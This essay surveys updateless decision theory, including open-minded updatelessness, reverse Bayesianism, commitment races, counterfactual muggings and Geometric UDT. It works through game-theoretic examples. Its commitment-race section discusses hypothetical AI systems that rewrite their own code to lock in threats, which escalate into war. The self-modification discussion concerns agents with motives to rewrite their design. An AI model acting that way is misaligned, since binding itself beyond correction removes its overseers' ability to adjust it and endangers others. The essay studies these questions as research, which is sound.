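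The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or "dare", meaning drive straight on. Alice's opponent is a predictor who moves first and knows exactly how she would respond to each of his moves. He dares if he expects her to swerve in response, and swerves if he expects her to dare. Alice loses nothing if she drives on after he swerves, 1 if she swerves after he dares, and 10 if they crash.

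Once the predictor has dared, Alice is better off swerving. But if he predicts that she would swerve, he will dare. She therefore commits at the start to dare no matter what he does. Since he will foresee this and swerve, she expects to lose nothing by committing.

Then she sees him dare, which her view of the game had ruled out. It now occurs to her for the first time that he might be "crazy", meaning that he dares no matter what he expects her to do. Such a driver need not be irrational. He might enjoy crashes, or he might have made an earlier commitment based on an idea of fairness that Alice has never come across. Let p be the probability she would have assigned before the game to his being crazy, if she had thought of it.

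| Alice's response to a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy one | Value before the game | Value if p = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare | He swerves: 0 | They crash: −10 | −10p | −5 |
| Swerve | He dares: −1 | He dares: −1 | −1 | −1 |

Compared with going straight, swerving leaves her 1 worse off against a normal predictor and 9 better off against a crazy one, so it is the better policy when p is above 1/10, and clearly so when p is 1/2.

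### Closed and open minds

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and carries on with her plan. Her choices are consistent over time, and every normal predictor gives way to her. Only a crazy predictor dares against her, and when one does, she always crashes.

Closed-mindedness also does not always determine what to do. If Alice finds out halfway through a board game that the rules forbid the move she had planned, she cannot follow her plan. Macé and colleagues suggest that in such cases she could be open-minded, or follow the possible policy closest to her plan.

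An open-minded updateless agent revises her prior. She replaces it with the one she now thinks she should have had at the start, given all the possibilities she is now aware of. She then switches to the policy that is best by this new prior, among those that fit what she has already done. With p at 1/2, Alice swerves and loses 1 instead of 10. (Abram Demski later used open-mindedness for another purpose, to let an updateless agent learn from experience.)

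An ordinary agent who updates on the dare compares losing 1 by swerving with losing 10 by crashing, and swerves whatever p is. The open-minded Alice instead sets p without counting the dare as evidence, and swerves only if p is above 1/10. If she sets p at 1/20, the expected value before the game was −0.5 for daring and −1 for swerving, so she dares and crashes. Open-mindedness therefore protects her from having overlooked crazy drivers only if she would have judged them likely enough.

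The proposal also helps with Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which may lack the probabilities it needs when an agent meets something she had never conceived of. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one author suggested using the probabilities she would or should have had if she had been more aware. These probabilities and the ranking of her strategies change as her awareness grows.

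### Frightening Alice into swerving

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. Her policy now needs two responses to a dare, one for when she has not thought of crazy drivers and one for when she has. A normal predictor can foresee both. If he expects her to swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he dares so that she will think of them. She then loses 1 to a driver who was never crazy and who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

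Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by making her aware of something, and her new policy then does worse against that adversary than her old one. They describe a second kind of open-minded agent who avoids this. She revises her policy as the first kind does unless the revision would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps a policy she found acceptable before. In Chicken she dares, as a closed-minded agent would. When p is 1/2, her policy has an expected payoff of −5 under her revised prior.

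After a dare, Alice can only dare or swerve. Only daring prevents a normal predictor from exploiting her, and only swerving is best by her revised prior, so she cannot have both advantages. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can reveal a fact that changes an agent's mind in his favour, if changing her mind is bad for her in the cases where he does this but good on average across all the possibilities.

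Macé and colleagues prefer the first kind of agent. If Alice had known about crazy drivers all along and had the same prior, she would have chosen to swerve, and a normal predictor would have exploited her in the same way. The first kind of agent accepts only losses that a fully aware agent would also have accepted.

One reader argued that if Alice knows her picture of the game is imperfect, she should allow for this from the beginning and then stick to her decision. One author agreed that she should give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that every specific possibility she has thought of is wrong. But she still has to decide what to do when a specific possibility replaces the catch-all. The catch-all also may not make her cautious enough. If she gives it a 5% chance and assumes the worst, that daring would then lead to a crash, daring still has an expected payoff of −0.5, compared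 with −1 for swerving.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who has not thought of every possible explanation and knows it. If she knew which explanations she was missing, she could give each a small probability and carry on as usual. Because she doesn't, the model has to add something to her ordinary beliefs to represent her suspicion that some are missing. Without that suspicion, an agent always acts as if the truth were among the explanations she is considering, even when surprises have already forced her to abandon several earlier sets of them. Alice lacked this suspicion before the dare, and she may lack it again once she has added crazy drivers to her list.

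### Where the new prior comes from

Alice's best choice now depends on p, and Macé and colleagues leave open how she should set it. They give the example of treating the two kinds of driver as equally likely, which makes p 1/2, but call it unrealistic. She would do better to ask what process, such as evolution, shaped the drivers she might meet, and how often it would produce a crazy one.

Economists and philosophers have looked for a general rule. The best known is reverse Bayesianism, from Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities and their probability passes to the rest. When awareness grows, probability has to move from the old possibilities to the new ones. Karni and Vierø's rule takes the same proportion from each old possibility. If P gives an agent's probabilities before the growth and P⁺ gives them afterwards,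 then for any two incompatible possibilities A and B that she already had in mind,

> P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

One of their examples is Columbus, who could not have included a new continent among the possible results of his voyage. Suppose he had considered only two results, reaching India and turning back, and had thought the first twice as likely. If he then gives a new continent a probability of 1/4, he has to cut each of the other two probabilities by a quarter. Reaching India falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and turning back from 1/3 to 1/4, so India is still twice as likely.

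The rule leaves Columbus free to choose the 1/4, and it doesn't help Alice with p, since she had only one kind of predictor in mind. It may also be wrong about the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose your partner claims to be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Then someone suggests that they were planning your surprise party. An affair should now seem less likely compared with friendship, but the rule keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same.

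A defender could split this into two steps. First you become aware of the party and keep the old ratio, and then you learn something that changes it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be a strange kind of learning, because nothing prompts it. This seems right, since you have only the suggestion of a party to go on in either step.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses a pair of cases to raise a different problem. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who lives with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and think Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Then you realize that the flat might have another tenant. You should still think Bob and the landlord are equally likely, but you should now think the singer is more likely to be a tenant than the landlord.

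In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should each stay at 1/2, and only the lion should lose probability. In both cases, you had thought of only one way for something to be true and then thought of another. Yet the probability of "a tenant is singing" should rise, while the probability of "tails" should stay the same. No rule based only on your earlier probabilities for the possibilities you had in mind can get both cases right.

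Mahtani explains this by arguing that people have attitudes towards things they have never consciously considered. Someone who finds another tenant in what looks like communal accommodation is mildly surprised, while someone who finds one in a cosy flat where they have often stayed is astonished. Their earlier attitudes differed, even though neither had thought about another tenant. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing the change into two stages, in which the agent first revises the set of possibilities and then extends her beliefs to it. A rule such as reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage, and Roussos argues that stating it properly requires a theory of the first.

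These differences could decide what Alice does. Suppose she had first considered only one kind of driver who never swerves, the drunk, and had given him a probability of 8%. That is below the threshold of 1/10, so she committed to daring. Now she thinks of another kind, who has sworn an oath never to swerve, and judges him as likely as the drunk. If the oath-taker is like the extra tenant, normal drivers and drunks stay in the ratio of 92 to 8. The two kinds who never swerve then have a combined probability of 16/108, or about 15%, and she should swerve. If the oath-taker is like the Stonehenge coin, she was wrong only about why some drivers never swerve, so their combined probability stays at 8% and she should dare.

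### Committing before thinking

Alice could avoid some of this trouble by thinking about drunks and oaths before she committed herself. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* explains why she might not take the time. An agent who cares only about consequences will threaten others when that benefits her and give in to threats when resisting would be worse for her. Among such agents, whoever commits first can dictate terms to the rest, so in Chicken the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins.

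"First" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. An agent who thinks hard about a rival may work out his commitment before making her own, and then it is too late for her to commit first. This risk creates the pressure to commit early that underlies Dai's difficulty over thinking time.

If both drivers throw out their steering wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

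The two ideas of fairness can lead to very different splits. Suppose the systems have $100 to divide, and the second has no use for more than $50. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets $66.67 and the second $33.33. If the first system has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, their demands add up to $116.67, and each considers the other to be demanding more than its fair share.

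People seldom get into this much trouble, partly because they have reputations to protect and find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she could not make herself carry out an arbitrary threat. An AI system might be able to bind itself just by altering its code. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem would be a big one, but he thought the stakes were high enough that it deserved much more attention.

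An agent gains an advantage if others know that it is updateless. Macé and colleagues therefore worry that the first AI systems with general abilities might rush to adopt some version of updatelessness before they have thought of the ideas of fairness that their rivals might hold. A closed-minded system would then act on its early commitments no matter what it later understood, while an open-minded one could commit early and keep thinking.

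Macé and colleagues mention three reasons why the system might decide to stop being open-minded. Open-mindedness could take too much computing power, it could lead the system towards beliefs or preferences that it does not currently endorse, or, as in the commitment race, rivals could find a fixed policy easier to simulate and so take it more seriously.

Kokotajlo doubted that open-mindedness would end the race in any case. If an agent behaves in a crazy way that its rivals had never imagined, they may revise their priors to include such behaviour, perhaps with a high probability, and then decide to give in. Agents would therefore race to frighten each other first. One author replied that this only gives rivals a reason to make an agent aware of things it would have wanted to be aware of from the start.

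Kokotajlo compared her to an ordinary victim of threats. Such a victim would also have wanted to give in if she had known from the beginning that someone would threaten her, yet people think of her as exploited. The author answered that the right comparison is with someone who knew she might meet a crazy driver, not someone who knew she would.

That answer is convincing as long as p does not depend on the rival's performance. But Alice thought of crazy drivers only because she saw someone dare, and a frightening experience can make a possibility seem more likely than it is. Suppose she would have set p at 1/20 after calm reflection, but sets it at 1/2 after seeing the dare. A normal predictor can then make her swerve when she should have dared even by the open-minded standard. Kokotajlo granted that a reconstructed prior is probably harder to manipulate than a belief that follows the evidence,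 because behaviour that the agent had already allowed for will not change it. He wanted to see in more detail how much of the problem this solves.

More recent proposals have not settled the matter. A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that each artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, avoid simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into a disaster.

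Anthony DiGiovanni's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which avoiding simulation would not help. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately check whether the other has done so. Both may lock in the demand before either can check, and they cannot both get 60%.

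### Learning without giving way

Martín Soto argues that open-mindedness cannot remove the trade-off between committing and learning. If an agent lets her action depend on a piece of information, she can respond better to it, but anyone who controls that information gains some control over her. If Alice swerves whenever she sees a dare, she avoids crashing into crazy drivers but encourages all the others to dare her. Ignoring dares removes that encouragement, but then she crashes into the crazy drivers.

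If she learned everything first and then decided which information to act on, that decision would depend on what she had learned, so a rival could influence it too. To prevent this, her earlier self has to make the decision, at a time when her prior may be badly wrong. Soto therefore thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that updatelessness would keep them out of commitment races.

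Yudkowsky claimed that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, except that someone might punish an agent specifically for having learned something. He thinks the punisher ought to lose by doing this too. His claim is convincing when the earlier self had wishes about how to use the discovery, as with the two sandwiches, but Alice's earlier self had no wishes about crazy drivers. One can ask what she would have wanted if she had thought of them, but the answer depends on p, which a rival may have influenced.

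In an exchange about commitment races, Yudkowsky also defended a way to resist pressure without ending every dispute in disaster. Suppose two agents can share $10 if they agree on a division and get nothing if they don't, and one of them thinks $5 each is fair. If the other demands $6, she accepts with a probability just below 5/6. His demand then earns him slightly less on average than the $5 he would have got by asking for an even split. She accepts a demand for $9 with a probability just below 5/9. She can apply this rule to a demand she never foresaw, because she does not need to know the reason for it.

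A critic objected that the other agent could use the same method with a different idea of fairness, and punish her for rejecting it. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents not to reward such attempts. The critic saw no reason to expect most such agents to start with compatible ideas of fairness.

A similar method would help Alice if she can make a random choice that the predictor cannot foresee and both drivers have the same payoffs. Suppose she responds to a dare by daring with probability just over 1/10 and swerving otherwise. A normal predictor who dared would expect to lose slightly more than 1, which is worse than swerving, so he swerves and Alice loses nothing. A crazy driver dares anyway, and she loses about 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on average.

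| Alice's response to a dare | p = 1/20 | p = 1/5 | p = 1/2 | p = 4/5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always dare | −0.5 | −2 | −5 | −8 |
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dare just over one time in ten | about −0.1 | about −0.38 | about −0.95 | about −1.52 |

When p is 1/5, the random policy is much better than either of the others, and no normal predictor can exploit it. Its advantage over swerving almost disappears by the time p reaches 1/2. When p is above about 0.53, Alice does best to swerve every time and accept that normal predictors will take advantage of her. Randomising therefore makes the conflict between the two kinds of open-mindedness rarer, but the conflict still occurs when p is large enough.

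### Who raises whose awareness

The normal predictor makes Alice aware of crazy drivers only because he benefits from it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies the same kind of motive in contracts. In one example, an economics professor hires a contractor to remodel her house but cannot conceive of everything that might affect his costs. Before she offers him terms, he can tell her about possibilities she has missed.

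If she has overlooked only ways the work could be expensive, every contractor with those higher costs has a reason to tell her, because the job would not be worth taking on the terms she would otherwise offer. But if she has overlooked only ways the work could be cheap, no contractor tells her, because one who has found a cheaper method earns more if she doesn't know about it.

The professor also learns from the contractor's decision to speak. Francetich and Schipper apply reverse Bayesianism only to the cost levels that the contractor's decision has not ruled out. An updateless Alice cannot use the dare in this way when she sets p. But she can still consider the predictor's motives when she compares policies, because each policy's value depends on how a normal predictor would respond to it.

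Pram and Schipper's *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) describes how several parties can commit themselves while expecting their awareness to grow. Each party reports its interests to a mediator as it currently understands them. The mediator tells everyone which new possibilities the reports have revealed, and each party may then elaborate on its report. They can repeat this until nobody wants to add anything, and then the mediator settles the outcome. The parties therefore commit to a procedure at the start without fixing the result. They need a mediator and enough patience to wait for one another, which two AI systems in a commitment race might not have.

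DiGiovanni works on safe Pareto improvements, a remedy that does not require the parties to agree about fairness. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two parties with incompatible demands might replace a destructive fight with a less harmful contest that gives each the same chance of winning as the fight would. Neither gives up any bargaining power, so even an agent who has never imagined the other's idea of fairness could accept the change. But the agent's commitments have to allow it, and DiGiovanni fears that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, may lock in commitments that rule it out.

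## The same lost coin toss, charged every week

Alice had to revise her prior because it left out a kind of driver, but an updateless agent can also get into trouble with a prior that leaves nothing out. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) shows this with a longer version of the counterfactual mugging. The coin comes up tails, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says it will keep coming back every week forever. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 every week that it predicted the agent would have paid after tails.

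Suppose she values money 0.1% less for each week she has to wait, or about 5% less a year. A dollar every week forever is then worth 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = $1,000 to her today.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay every week | +$10,000,000 | −$100,000 | $4,950,000 |
| Pay for 52 weeks, then refuse | about +$507,000 | about −$5,070 | about $251,000 |
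| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A payment t weeks from now adds $4,950 × 0.999ᵗ to the value of her policy, which is positive however large t is. If UDT tells her to pay once, it tells her to pay every time. (Demski assumes that she can afford it, and that an extra dollar is worth as much to her when she is poor as when she is rich.)

Demski expects many people to start balking. By the hundredth week, someone who keeps paying has handed over $10,000 for the sake of a result that never happened, and may feel like a fool. He thinks people would be even more uneasy if Omega kept citing the same digit of pi.

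Not everyone shares this reaction. One reader was happy to pay for another 50 years. A second pointed out that Omega could have come once and asked for a regular payment for life, which would pose much the same choice. This seems right because the weekly mugging just multiplies the sums in the original by 1,000. Demski later conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already agree with him. His stronger argument concerns where the agent got her prior.

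### Lizard World

Textbook verdicts rest on the assumption that the agent's prior matches the problem description. If the problem includes a fair coin, her prior gives heads a probability of one half and contains nothing else relevant. A real agent has to find out which problem she is facing. Demski therefore thinks "UDT pays Omega" is shorthand for a longer claim, which is that the agent pays when she has lived long enough to learn a fair amount about the world, has strong evidence that Omega is playing the game it describes, and has nothing else in her prior that gives her a reason to refuse.

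An agent who updates meets the last condition almost automatically, because her evidence rules out most of the other possibilities. An updateless agent still counts possibilities she has since ruled out when she ranks her policies, so the condition is harder for her to meet.

In Demski's Lizard World example, an agent who has not yet observed anything thinks she is equally likely to find herself on Earth or in a world run by lizards. The lizards admire agents who update, and will give her a reward worth R if her policy is to act as an updating agent would, which includes refusing to pay Omega on Earth. By her prior, a policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 and one of refusing is worth 0.5 × R. If R is more than $4,950, then under UDT she should refuse, even if she has lived on Earth for 40 years without seeing a lizard.

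Half is an absurdly high probability for Lizard World, but a lower one only raises the price. If her prior gives it a probability of ℓ, she refuses when

> R > $4,950 × (1 − ℓ)/ℓ.

If the lizards' world has a probability of one in a million, they have to offer about $5 billion. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world she knows nothing about, but a broad prior gives some probability to many strange worlds, some with enormous rewards. Limiting how much she can value any reward would help, because lizards in a sufficiently improbable world could then never offer enough to outweigh what is at stake on Earth.

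Agents who update have a similar problem. Someone who gives enough credence to a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples will avoid apples all her life. Demski thinks the problem is worse for UDT, because the apple-avoider is responding to something that might still be true, whereas the updateless agent obeys lizards she knows she will never meet. Another reply, like the one about Yes-mega, is that worlds that reward paying may cancel out those that reward refusing. Demski admitted that he had overstated how inevitable the problem is, but he doubts that everything cancels out. He expects that an agent with a broad prior would often be swayed more by such worlds than by what she knows about her own.

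An agent who selects policies still does not need a list of situations. But the answers she works out depend on her prior, and later evidence will not correct a bad prior.

### How an updateless agent might learn

An agent following UDT still uses whatever evidence Omega holds fixed, as in the earlier example with a hidden bit. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging for $10, with a prize of $100, in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what she would have done after the tosses she actually saw, then under UDT she should estimate the bias from them and pay if her chance of losing was below 10/11. If Omega instead considers how often she would have paid across all the tosses she might have seen, she should pay regardless of what she saw.

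Demski proposes two standards for an agent who learns more reliably than this. P₀ is her starting prior, and Pₙ is what she would believe if she updated on her first n observations.

An agent satisfies Learning-UDT if, for every n, there is a time after which all her decisions are best under Pₙ. This includes her original prior, P₀, so her decisions must eventually be best under both P₀ and each of her later beliefs. In the weekly mugging this is impossible, because paying every week is best under P₀, but never paying is best under any belief she holds after learning that the coin landed tails. Learning-UDT is therefore mainly a restriction on priors. It rules out those that give significant weight to such endless links between possibilities.

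Eventual Learning changes the procedure instead. At time t the agent follows UDT, but with P_f(t) as her prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. For example, she might always use a prior that is a year out of date. If Omega asks for payment every week over the same toss, she pays for 52 weeks, losing $5,200, and then stops because her prior now includes the fact that the coin landed tails. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, she keeps paying, since a year-old prior cannot include this week's result. Once she has known for a year that she is on Earth, the lizards no longer affect her.

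The definition does not specify how fast f must grow. Setting f(t) = t also satisfies it, and produces an agent who updates at once and never pays. Demski wants slower learning. He also does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and uses the condition mainly to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn.

A later reviewer of the post accepts that nobody can stick perfectly to a prior and also learn, and suggests that agents stick to the prior about physical facts but learn about logical ones. Such an agent, it seems, would keep paying over the coin but stop paying over the digit of pi.

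### A motive to rewrite herself

Demski attributes the main objection to an imaginary critic, who argues that any agent who updates will later depart from the plan she now thinks best, so she has a motive to rewrite herself. This motive can be strong. Before the toss, the agent with the year-old prior expects the payments after week 52 to be worth about $4.7 million, and she knows that she will refuse to make them. She would therefore spend almost that much to remove the rule that makes her learn.

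The critic also rejects the other remedy, a prior without endless links between possibilities, arguing that it amounts to advising people to be deluded unless there is some reason why the real world contains no such links. Demski grants that reality does not forbid weekly muggings or Lizard Worlds. He compares the restriction to a common assumption in research on learning, that the world contains no fatal traps. Nobody believes this assumption, but without it an agent might never have good reason to explore. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power can only believe in finitely many such links at once, which might justify part of the restriction.

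On rewriting, Demski replied that nobody had shown UDT to be any better. Researchers say a design "tiles" if an agent with that design has no wish to change it. In August 2024 Demski knew of no theorem that UDT tiles. He expected that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite herself, because she could see as well as he could that UDT has trouble learning.

The first half of that reply was out of date within seven months, when Demski and colleagues published their proof that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The theorem holds for any prior, however bad, provided that payoffs depend only on behaviour. The lizards in Lizard World reward only behaviour, so the agent there has no motive to rewrite herself. She will go on refusing Omega on Earth and see nothing wrong with it. This counts against Demski's guess that such an agent would rewrite herself, but it also weakens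 the critic's objection, since an agent's contentment with her design is no evidence of whether her prior is good.

His guess could still be right about an agent whose prior includes beings who reward rewriting for its own sake, because the theorem assumes there are none. One reader suggested that a person deciding today how to program an AI may be deciding much as other people do, while the AI, facing the same choice a thousand years later, may be deciding much as other AIs do. The two decisions would then be evidence about different things, so the person might not want to leave the choice to the AI. Demski answered that the theorems have to assume there are no such differences, which the reader thought was a big assumption to rely on in practice.

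Demski and colleagues also have a more realistic theorem, for agents who choose one response at a time and cannot predict exactly what they will do later. It allows only rewrites that change a single response. It also assumes that the agent can judge how good her later choice will be without knowing what it is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that her motive to rewrite herself is at most as large as her error in this judgment, and that the average error shrinks to zero with enough experience. This requires either a further assumption about her situation or a commitment to keep trying every combination of choices.

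None of these results supplies a good prior. Demski and colleagues call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible", because her initial beliefs about mathematics can be almost anything.

### Which prior is the right one?

The critic also argues that an agent has no choice but to trust her own prior, because it is the most accurate description of the world she can give and, by her own calculations, no other beliefs would serve her better. Demski answers that this is true only of beliefs she can write out in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, perhaps because he has seen more, without knowing what they are.

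The critic accepts this but says it doesn't require Alice to change her prior. If she trusts Bob, her probability for rain, given that Bob's is 70%, is already 70%. When she finds out what Bob thinks, she will act on it as she would on any other observation. Demski replies that to do this, Alice must be able to represent every set of beliefs Bob might have, which may be impossible if his are as complicated as hers.

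Demski then asks what prior people should give an AI if they knew exactly what they valued. The critic says they should give it their own. But nobody knows precisely what their own prior is. Suppose people have narrowed it down to two candidates, the AI could work out which is correct, and acting on a mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct one. The critic agrees that they would want the AI to learn which prior is correct. Demski says people are in the same position as this AI, since they are still working out which prior they endorse, so they should not be entirely updateless either.

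One reader doubted that the example requires any updating, for much the same reason as with the two sandwiches. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An updateless agent with enough time will do the calculation and open the envelope with the $100. Demski accepted this for simple cases, but he thinks learning fails where one hypothesis gives the agent reason to care what she would do if another were true, as in Lizard World.

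### Letting the hypotheses bargain

Two other researchers suggested to Demski that an updateless agent might act as if each possibility in her prior had a representative, and these representatives bargained over her policy. If she maximizes expected value, a large enough gain in one possibility can outweigh any loss in another, but this isn't necessarily true if the representatives bargain.

Demski gives a rough example. The agent has $500, and Omega will visit her five times about the same coin toss. She maximises the product of her final wealth after heads and her final wealth after tails, as in Nash's bargaining solution, rather than their average.

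| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

UDT recommends paying all five times and ending up with nothing after tails. The product is highest if she pays twice. This matches the feeling that one should pay Omega for a while and then stop, but it depends on the generous assumption that both sides get $0 if they fail to agree. If they would keep their $500 instead, the representative for tails has no reason to agree to any payment, as Demski acknowledges.

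### Geometric UDT

In November 2025 Demski turned the idea into a definite proposal, *Geometric UDT*. His example is an AI that, once switched on, has to find out what people value. They value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and the AI will soon be able to tell which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

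If people care only about their own universe, then under UDT the AI should find out what they value and make that. But they might also care about what the AI would have made if they had valued the other thing. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours". People can have them without believing that other universes exist, since someone who cares about what happens inside simulations or mathematical structures may care about a detailed model of another universe.

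| Policy | Expected value, ordinary values | Expected value, nosy values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

An AI with nosy values that follows UDT makes rainbows whatever it learns, because rainbows take slightly fewer resources to make. If people actually value puppies, they get nothing they want.

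Geometric UDT starts from a fallback policy, π_b, which is what an agent who updates would do. It then picks

> the π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses Hᵢ, of (E[U | Hᵢ, π] − E[U | Hᵢ, π_b]).

Each factor is the gain over the fallback if that hypothesis is true. In another version, Demski raises each factor to the power of the hypothesis's probability, so the result depends less on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. As one reader noticed, the product of two losses is positive, so the agent must first discard any policy that does worse than the fallback under some hypothesis. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* includes this step in its account of Nash bargaining.

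In Demski's example the fallback is to make what people turn out to value. It gives 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies, and no policy improves on one figure without lowering the other. The AI therefore has no reason to fill the universe with rainbows regardless. (Making the opposite gives the same two figures, so the formula cannot choose between them.)

A reader objected that if people's values really are this nosy, always making rainbows is correct, because it has the highest expected value. Demski agreed, provided that "half rainbows, half puppies" is the best description of what people want. But if people have definite values and just don't know what they are, he prefers a policy guaranteed to do reasonably well by those values, whatever they are, over one that maximises expected value.

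Following the formula can also mean making a trade. Suppose the universe where people value puppies has room for 200 units of rainbows but only 45 of puppies, with everything else unchanged.

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected value | Product of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make what they turn out to value | 100 | 45 | 72.5 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 | Discarded |
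| Always make puppies | 0 | 135 | 67.5 | Discarded |
| Make the opposite | 200 | 90 | 145 | 100 × 45 = 4,500 |

UDT still makes rainbows everywhere. Geometric UDT makes the opposite of what people value, which doubles the score under both hypotheses. An agent who maximised expected value would do the same if her prior gave rainbows about 31% instead of 50%. Demski calls this adjusted prior "fair", as opposed to the agent's honest one. But if people love rainbows, the AI would fill their universe with puppies in exchange for rainbows in a universe that does not exist. Someone who no longer wanted to pay Omega by the hundredth week may find this little better.

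Demski points out that the proposal fails if every change that helps under one hypothesis hurts under another. The product is then zero at best, so the agent has no reason to accept even a change that would help under all the other hypotheses. Very broad priors may contain many such pairs. He suggests that the agent might instead look for a policy that does well under a large enough group of hypotheses.

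He says that Geometric UDT addresses the problems he raised in 2024, but it doesn't seem to solve Lizard World. With Earth and Lizard World as the two hypotheses, an agent who updates refuses Omega, so the fallback already earns the lizards' reward. Paying Omega would gain $4,950 on Earth and lose R in Lizard World, so the formula rules it out, even if R is $1 and the prior gives Lizard World one chance in a million. An agent using ordinary UDT would at least pay in that case. If the fallback were to act on a year-old prior, an agent who had long known that she was on Earth would pay Omega, and the lizards' reward could not change her decision, because refusing would leave her worse off on Earth.
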